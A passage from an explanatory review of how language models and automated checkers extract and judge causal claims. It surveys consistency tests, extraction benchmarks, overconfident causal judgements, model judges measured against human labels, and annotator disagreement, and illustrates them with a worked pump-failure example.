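For claims without numbers, Jahn and Janzing randomised which variable came first in each pair and ran each model ten times. Only one of the resulting statement graphs was fully consistent, and it linked every pair of variables.

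Some of the inconsistency could come from the instructions. The prompt asked models to report an effect only if changing one variable would "significantly change" the other, and confounding only if it explained most of the correlation. The three conditions count any effect, however small. Two successive effects of 0.3 produce an indirect effect of only 0.09, which a model could reasonably leave out. The models also had to choose a single direction for each pair, even where effects may run both ways, as with income and health.

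### Consistency and informativeness

If a list claims an effect and confounding for every pair, no indirect effect or confounding can be missing, so the second and third conditions are met automatically. The arrows then only need to follow a single order. This is still a real test, since randomly directed arrows between seven variables would pass only about 0.24% of the time. But a model can pass by choosing any order and keeping to it, even if the order is wrong.

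A list of causal claims that links every pair of variables allows any correlation between them, so no table of correlations could contradict it. Gemma 3 27B was the only model with no inconsistencies in its confounding claims, and it linked all or nearly all the pairs in every run. Faller and colleagues describe an algorithm with the same weakness. It orders the variables by a simple statistic, then draws an arrow and adds confounding between every pair. Its graphs for different subsets of the variables never conflict, even when the order is wrong.

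A list that denies every effect and all confounding is also consistent, but it is easy to refute with data. It implies that no variables are correlated, yet access to sanitation and life expectancy have a correlation of 0.82 in the Gapminder data. Comparing the claims with the data can therefore expose a list with too few links, but not one that links every variable to every other.

Jahn and Janzing conclude that nobody should judge causal claims by consistency alone. In their scores for graphs with at most two thirds of the possible links, more capable models again tended to be more consistent. The best of these graphs, from a Claude Opus model, scored 4 and had 11 of 21 possible arrows and 14 of 21 possible two-headed arrows. The two-thirds limit is arbitrary, and graphs below it can still differ in density. It would be fairer to compare each graph with random graphs that have the same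 number of links.

### What ordinary prose would require

A summary rarely makes a causal claim about every pair of events. One with 30 events has 435 pairs but may make only ten causal claims. The January preprint scores the incompatibility of incomplete lists of claims by filling the gaps in whatever way gives the lowest score. In the final paper, Jahn and Janzing leave incomplete lists to future work.

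Filling the gaps this way would make the check very weak. Most texts state causes but seldom deny them, so the program could add every missing effect and confounding claim without penalty, and only cycles would still count as errors. Output B from the pump example makes only one causal claim, that the closed valve caused the overflow, so it cannot contain a cycle. The check would catch more errors if the text also denied some causes, as in "The pump failure had nothing to do with the overflow".

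A more basic problem is that the compatibility score needs correlations, which can't be computed for events that each happened only once, such as a pump failure and an overflow.

Some checks work on claims about single events. *Improving Large Language Models in Event Relation Logical Prediction* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) combines claims about cause with claims about time. For each pair of events, a model states whether they are the same event, how they are related in time, whether one caused the other, and whether one is part of the other. These four answers can be compared in six pairs, and 11 rules determine which answers conflict. In one example, ChatGPT said that a fire caused a collapse and that the two were simultaneous. The rules do not allow this, so one of the six pairs of answers conflicts and the inconsistency score is 1/6.

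In a small pilot test, 63% of ChatGPT's answers about event relations were inconsistent. That model is now old, so the more lasting finding is that removing the inconsistencies did not improve accuracy to the same degree. Sakhawat and colleagues found something similar for event order. Making a model's timeline consistent helped mainly by filling in missing answers, and always guessing the most common relation filled them in better. Output B would also pass a consistency check on event order, because it places the valve closure before the overflow it supposedly caused.

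A causal graph can be tested against a single event if there are measurements of how the system normally behaves. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) uses the principle that a slightly unusual value rarely causes an extremely unusual one. Suppose that on the day of an accident, water flowed into a tank at a rate seen on one day in ten, but the water reached a height seen on one day in 10,000. If flow were the only cause of the water level, and the level was responding to it normally, an effect this much rarer than its cause would typically have a probability of at most 0.0001/0.1, or one in 1,000. That is strong evidence against a graph in which the only arrow to the water level comes from flow.

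The method needs numerical readings from ordinary days. The tester must also know which variables malfunctioned on their own, or at least the maximum number that did. A factory may have such records for its pumps, but novels and news stories do not provide them.

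## How automated causal checks compare with human judgement

A consistency check can show that causal claims conflict, but not which are true. To determine that, a checker has to extract the claims from a text, check each causal link against the evidence, and produce verdicts that people would accept. Researchers have tested these steps against annotated graphs and human labels, though on different texts and with different models.

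### Extracting a causal graph from real text

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), Saklad, Chadha and colleagues tested whether models can recover a whole causal graph from a long document. They collected 292 research papers, each centred on one *causal loop diagram*, a drawing of how the variables in a system affect one another. Students copied the diagrams into lists of arrows. The average diagram has 25 variables and 37 arrows. A language model removed explicit references to the diagram from each paper. The tested models received the remaining text, about 40,000 characters on average, and the number of variables to find.

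Another model, DeepSeek v3.2, compared the tested models' graphs with the published ones. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an F1 of 0.535 out of 1. That score covers both variables and arrows, and items missing from the published diagram can still earn credit if the text supports them. The best F1 is 0.297 when only arrows are scored and they must match the diagram. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

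Most of the arrows that did not match had some basis in the text:

| Model | Arrows that match the diagram | Arrows with some support in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.2% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | 22.9% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 66.5% |

At least 55% of Claude Opus 4.5's arrows had support in the text but no counterpart in the diagram. Exact matching counts all of these as errors, even though a diagram shows only the causes its authors chose to include, at the level of detail they chose.

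Exact-match scoring can give valid causal arrows the same score as real errors. In a paper about livelihoods in the Qinba Mountains, the diagram has arrows from rainfall, sunshine and arable land to total grain output, which in turn affects the county's GDP. An economist who tried to draw the paper's diagram connected the same three causes to total household income. Saklad and colleagues consider this a valid, broader version, but none of the three arrows would match exactly. DeepSeek R1 also missed all three, but its answer was worse because it left out rainfall and sunshine and connected arable land to cash crops.

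One expert's answer to one paper doesn't show how well people would do on the whole benchmark. A perfect score may also be impossible, because 12% of the variables in the diagrams, as counted by a model, do not appear in the text even indirectly.

Saklad and colleagues then gave the models the variable names, leaving only the arrows to find. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.551. The researchers compare this with the earlier 0.535 and conclude that the main difficulty is causal reasoning, not identifying the variables. However, the 0.535 includes credit for variables and for support in the text. The strict arrow score of 0.297 is a closer, though still rough, comparison, and by that measure providing the names nearly doubled the score. Much of the mismatch may therefore come from models choosing different variables than the authors did, not from wrong ideas about what causes what.

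The score also depends on which model is the judge. Gemini 3 Flash ranked the graphs much as DeepSeek v3.2 did, but their scores differed by about 0.12 on average, which is more than the gap between the first- and eighth-ranked of the ten models tested. Saklad and colleagues compared the judge with other models, not with human graders.

The diagrams also show a limit of consistency checks. About 90% of them contain a feedback loop, in which one variable affects another that later affects the first. Every such loop would be an error under Jahn and Janzing's conditions, although experts drew the loops in these diagrams on purpose.

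### Judging single arrows

When the evidence does not settle whether one thing caused another, a checker may fall back on its model's existing assumptions. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) tested such assumptions in 12 open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs, each model had to answer whether the first directly causes the second. The prompts gave the variables' names and sometimes their definitions, but no source text.

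The models drew far too many arrows. On the largest graph, which has 186 variables, fewer than 2% of the arrows they drew were in the reference. The mistakes were more frequent for some kinds of pair than for others:

| Relation of A to B in the reference graph | Models that wrongly answered "A directly causes B" | Share of these errors with a stated confidence of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| B directly causes A | 36.0% | 84.6% |
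| A affects B only through other variables | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| Any other pair without an arrow from A to B | 28.2% | 78.4% |

If exposure to a virus leads to infection and infection leads to a positive test, a model may claim that exposure directly causes the positive test. In the pump example, a checker with the same tendency could accept the blown fuse as the direct cause of the overflow. It could also reverse cause and effect and accept that the valve closure caused the pump failure. Given this false link, the rules of Rebboud and colleagues would support Output B.

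These percentages pool all six graphs, and the largest graph supplies about 84% of the questions. But the difference between indirect and other pairs appears in all six graphs, and reversed pairs have a higher error rate than other pairs in five. The clustering is in error rates, not totals. About 89% of all wrong arrows fall in the last row because unrelated or distantly related pairs are so numerous.

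Some of the indirect errors are debatable, because whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph contains. If the graph had not included infection, the arrow from exposure to the positive test would have been correct. A missing arrow may also reflect a choice made in building the graph, as Kumar and colleagues caution, but a reversed arrow is harder to defend.

Wrong answers tended to come with higher stated confidence than right ones. The AUC-ROC of stated confidence was 45% for the larger models and 36% for the smaller ones, both below chance. Agreement between five styles of prompt separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUC-ROC of 77% for the larger models. Keeping only the arrows that at least four of the five prompts produced removed 45% of all arrows and raised precision from 25% to 33%, so two thirds of the remaining arrows were still absent from the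 reference graph. With only six graphs, the advantage of agreement over stated confidence was not statistically significant.

Models can still report false causal relations when they are given the text. *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (Zhao and Yan, 2026) used news sentences in which annotators had marked whether pairs of events were causally related. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, labelled 88.8% of the non-causal pairs as causal. In one sentence, a lawyer argues that an actress should be allowed to stay at a treatment centre until a judge approves her placement. The model labelled the argument as a cause of the approval, although the sentence doesn't establish that the judge approved anything.

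Fine-tuning on examples of careful reasoning cut the model's false-positive rate to 37.1%. The published accuracies imply that the model also recognised fewer of the real causal pairs, about 69% compared with 95% before training. Only about 18% of the test pairs are causal, so roughly 29% of the causal links it reported after training would match the annotations. The published accuracies also imply false-positive rates of about 71% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 75% for GPT-4, so the larger models in the comparison also tended to report false links. However, GPT-4 is old, and these figures are poor evidence about the best models of late 2026.

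The task was also easier than checking a causal claim, because the question was only whether two events are causally related. A model could correctly answer that the pump failure and the valve closure are related while being wrong about which caused the other.

### Model judges against human labels

A judge can also check whether each step of an explanation follows from the ones before it. For *C²-Faith* (2026), Mittal and Arike took 450 solutions to maths problems in which people had marked every step as correct. They had a language model replace one step near the middle of each solution with a plausible step that didn't follow. Three judges then had to decide whether a given step followed from the earlier ones and, in a separate task, find the faulty step in a whole solution.

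| Judge | Faulty steps detected | Sound steps rejected | Exact faulty step located | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most faulty steps partly because it rejected many steps, whether or not they were faulty. All three judges were much better at detecting a fault than at locating it. A judge that correctly rejects a causal explanation may therefore identify the wrong link as faulty.

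Mittal and Arike use "causal" for a step that follows logically, so their results do not directly measure judgements about events. Errors in prose may well be harder to detect. The faulty steps that o4-mini missed contained fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught, and the few that all three judges missed were typically plausible-sounding edits in ordinary language.

The judges also overlooked missing steps. After Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps from the solutions, the judges still gave average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4. GPT-4.1 gave 2.2 when it could see what was missing. A judge with this weakness might pass an explanation that goes from the blown fuse to the overflow without mentioning the pump.

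News events are closer to the claims in an ordinary summary. In *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts*, Koupaee, Bai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o draw causal graphs of events in news articles and compared the links with existing annotations. Balanced accuracy was 70.9% with a direct prompt and 79.3% when four copies of the model, each told to focus on something different, such as time or common sense, discussed the links for up to three rounds.

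In a separate test, Koupaee and colleagues had GPT-4 compare explanations of why an event was likely, partly on how well the events in each explanation were causally connected. They report that the results changed little when people did the rating. This supports using a model to decide which of two systems is better overall. It gives less reason to trust the model's rating of a single explanation, because two raters can reach similar totals while disagreeing on individual cases, as happened with CliniCIRCA's timelines.

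Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, found the same problem between automatic metrics. They compared five metrics on 11 datasets in which people had marked whether a document supports a claim. Two of the metrics, GPT-4 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter model called Bespoke-MiniCheck, had similar average balanced accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%) but often flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 test sets made from these datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either metric were flagged by both.

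The metrics also relied on shared wording. They tended to reject supported claims with heavy paraphrasing and accept unsupported claims that copied most of their words from the document. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the greatest overlap. Godbole and Jia measured overlap as the share of a claim's pairs of neighbouring words that also appear in the document. By this measure, a false claim about the pump can look better than a true one:

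| Claim | True according to the note? | Word pairs found in the note |
|---|---|---|
| "The tank overflowed because the valve had closed." | no | 4 of 7 |
| "A breakdown of the pump made the water spill over." | yes | 2 of 9 |

Changing a word or two is often enough to make a stated cause wrong, so causal errors are probably among those these metrics detect least well. Causal claims may also connect events from distant parts of a document. When Godbole and Jia split long documents into chunks for Bespoke-MiniCheck, it became more likely to reject claims whose wording came from more than one chunk. However, they tested support in general and did not report separate results for causal claims.

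A small set of human labels can correct some of this. On one set of answers to search questions, the metric's estimate of how often a system made unsupported claims was off by an average of 14.4 percentage points. After Godbole and Jia adjusted the metric's threshold using labels for one system, the average error for the other systems fell to 3.4 points. The adjustment makes the estimated rate more accurate, but the metric can still be wrong about individual claims.

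### How errors multiply

A complete check combines several of these steps. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a checker extracts 90% of causal claims correctly, matches 90% of the events correctly and judges 90% of the arrows correctly. If mistakes at the three steps are independent, the share of claims that get through without a mistake is

$$0.9\times0.9\times0.9=0.729$$

or about 73%. For an output with ten causal claims, the chance that the checker handles all of them correctly is only about 4%. If a person took over the extraction and made no mistakes, the share for a single claim would rise to 81%.

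Mistakes at different steps are unlikely to be independent, because a vague sentence may be hard to extract, match and judge. If each of these three steps failed on 10% of claims, 90% of claims would pass all three without a mistake if the failures fell on the same claims, but only 70% would if they fell on different ones. A mistake at one step also doesn't always make the final verdict wrong, since a checker can reject a false claim for a bad reason.

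In C²-Faith, o4-mini rejected 10.4% of sound steps when it checked them one at a time. A typical solution has 13 steps, so if mistakes were independent, it would reject about 76% of sound solutions. When it read whole solutions, it rejected 40.4% of the sound ones. The instructions for the two tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that multiplying single-step error rates can overestimate how often a checker rejects sound solutions.

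Errors in automated checks accumulate. On a set of dialogue summaries, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points, depending on which system wrote the summaries. It underestimated the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim by up to 29.8 points.

### How far people agree

All these scores treat human labels as the right answer, but people disagree about causes too. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *iTAG*, had 11 trained annotators draw causal graphs for medical, business and legal texts. Each text came with a fixed list of 3 to 10 concepts. Annotators could draw an arrow only for a direct cause that the text supported. Their agreement was 0.79 on Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed ($D_o$) with the disagreement expected by chance ($D_e$):

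$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.79, the annotators disagreed about a fifth as much as they would have by chance.

That is good agreement, but the rules removed many of the choices on which readers differ. The fixed list settled which concepts to include and how broad they should be, and the rule about direct causes settled whether to draw some of the arrows. For example, according to one sample text in *iTAG*, talent enhances skills, and people with knowledge and skills typically succeed. A reader might want an arrow from talent to success, but the rule excludes it because skills come in between. People who drew their own graphs without these rules would probably agree less.

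Saklad and colleagues report a much higher kappa of 0.99, but their annotators were copying finished diagrams rather than deciding what caused what.

People's agreement on the order of events is similar to that in *iTAG*. Kappa was 0.83 for the two researchers who checked disaster reports for Eirew and colleagues, and 0.82 for *LongNovel*'s temporal errors. These tasks were narrower, though, and neither required people to work out the relation between every pair of events in a text. The tasks and statistics differ too much to show whether people agree more about time or about causes.

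### Why careful readers differ

Readers use their own knowledge to infer causes that a text only implies. If we shorten the pump note to "The pump failed. The tank overflowed", someone who knows that the pump drains the tank will infer that its failure caused the overflow. Someone who thinks the pump fills the tank will not make that inference and may look for another cause. A third reader may mark only the order of events, because the text contains no causal word. Instructions can settle whether annotators should count implied causes, but annotators may still differ in what they know about pumps.

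Background conditions lead to a different kind of disagreement. The tank would not have overflowed that day if it had been twice as large, so its size passes the usual test of whether changing the cause would have changed the effect. Few people would call the size the cause, because they expect an explanation to identify something that changed or went wrong. An engineer designing a replacement might reasonably call it the cause.

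Koupaee and colleagues give an example from the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The four copies of GPT-4o considered four events, including the bank's specialisation in financing start-ups and depositors' rush to withdraw their money. They treated the specialisation as context rather than a cause. But a bank with more varied customers might have survived, so an analyst could call the specialisation an important condition for the collapse.

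The copies also disagreed about the direction of causation. Three gave the withdrawals as the cause of the collapse, while the copy that focused on common sense gave the collapse as the cause of the withdrawals. Both answers can be partly right if "collapse" covers a period of visible trouble as well as the final failure, because the trouble could have prompted the withdrawals and the withdrawals could have caused the failure. Treating the trouble and the failure as separate events would remove the conflict. These were copies of one model with different instructions, so their disagreement illustrates an ambiguity but isn't evidence of how often people disagree.

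Assigning blame also requires judging who had a duty to act. Suppose a contractor skipped an inspection that would have revealed the faulty fuse, and the operator ignored an alarm. Either could have prevented the overflow, and each might name the other as the cause in its report. They could accept the same causal graph and still disagree about who should have acted. Comparing causal graphs cannot resolve that disagreement, so a checker that marks one report as wrong favours one party's view of it.

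### Separating errors from disagreements

A verdict is clearly an error if it conflicts with what the source text states, or if the checker misread the claim. It may be a reasonable disagreement if careful people with the same text and the same instructions also divide over it. The pump example gives cases of both:

| Checker's verdict | What the evidence contains | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "The valve closure caused the pump to fail" is supported | The pump failed first, and the operator closed the valve because of it | Error |
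| "The blown fuse caused the overflow" is unsupported | The fuse caused the pump failure, which caused the overflow | Error, unless the instructions require a direct cause |
| "The tank was too small, which caused the overflow" is unsupported | The tank holds 5,000 litres | Reasonable disagreement about a background condition |
| "The contractor caused the overflow" is supported | The contractor skipped an inspection, and the operator ignored an alarm | A judgement about responsibility |

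To tell the two apart, a tester can have several people label the same claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. If they agree and the checker differs, the checker is probably wrong. If they are split, the tester should record the split. Wang and colleagues combined their 11 annotators' graphs by majority vote, which is convenient for scoring but treats an arrow with six votes the same as one with eleven. Koupaee and colleagues likewise turned graded causality scores into yes-or-no labels, counting anything above 50 as causal. A model then gets no credit for accepting a pair with a score of 49 and full credit for accepting one with a score of 51.

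Annotators can all agree and still be wrong. Annotations contain differences of opinion but also plain mistakes, such as the impossible timelines among the annotations of Sakhawat and colleagues. When a strong checker contradicts a label, someone should reread the text before counting the result against the checker.

A person should judge the claim when the text leaves the causal link open and the verdict rests on the model's background knowledge, because the models Kumar and colleagues tested were both unreliable and confident in such cases. The same applies when different prompts or metrics give conflicting verdicts. Claims about responsibility also need a person, preferably one who knows the relevant duties and can hear from both sides.

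For other claims, a checker can reduce how much people have to read. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 causal claims are wrong, and that a judge checks them as accurately as o4-mini checked single steps in maths. It would flag about 46 of the wrong claims and 99 of the sound ones. A reviewer would then read 145 claims instead of 1,000 and miss four errors. With DeepSeek-V3.1's rates, the reviewer would read about 329 claims and miss three.

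Four missed errors may be acceptable in a collection of news summaries. But a person should check every causal claim that someone will act on in accident reports or medical records, including the ones the judge passed, because one wrong cause can lead to the wrong repair or treatment.
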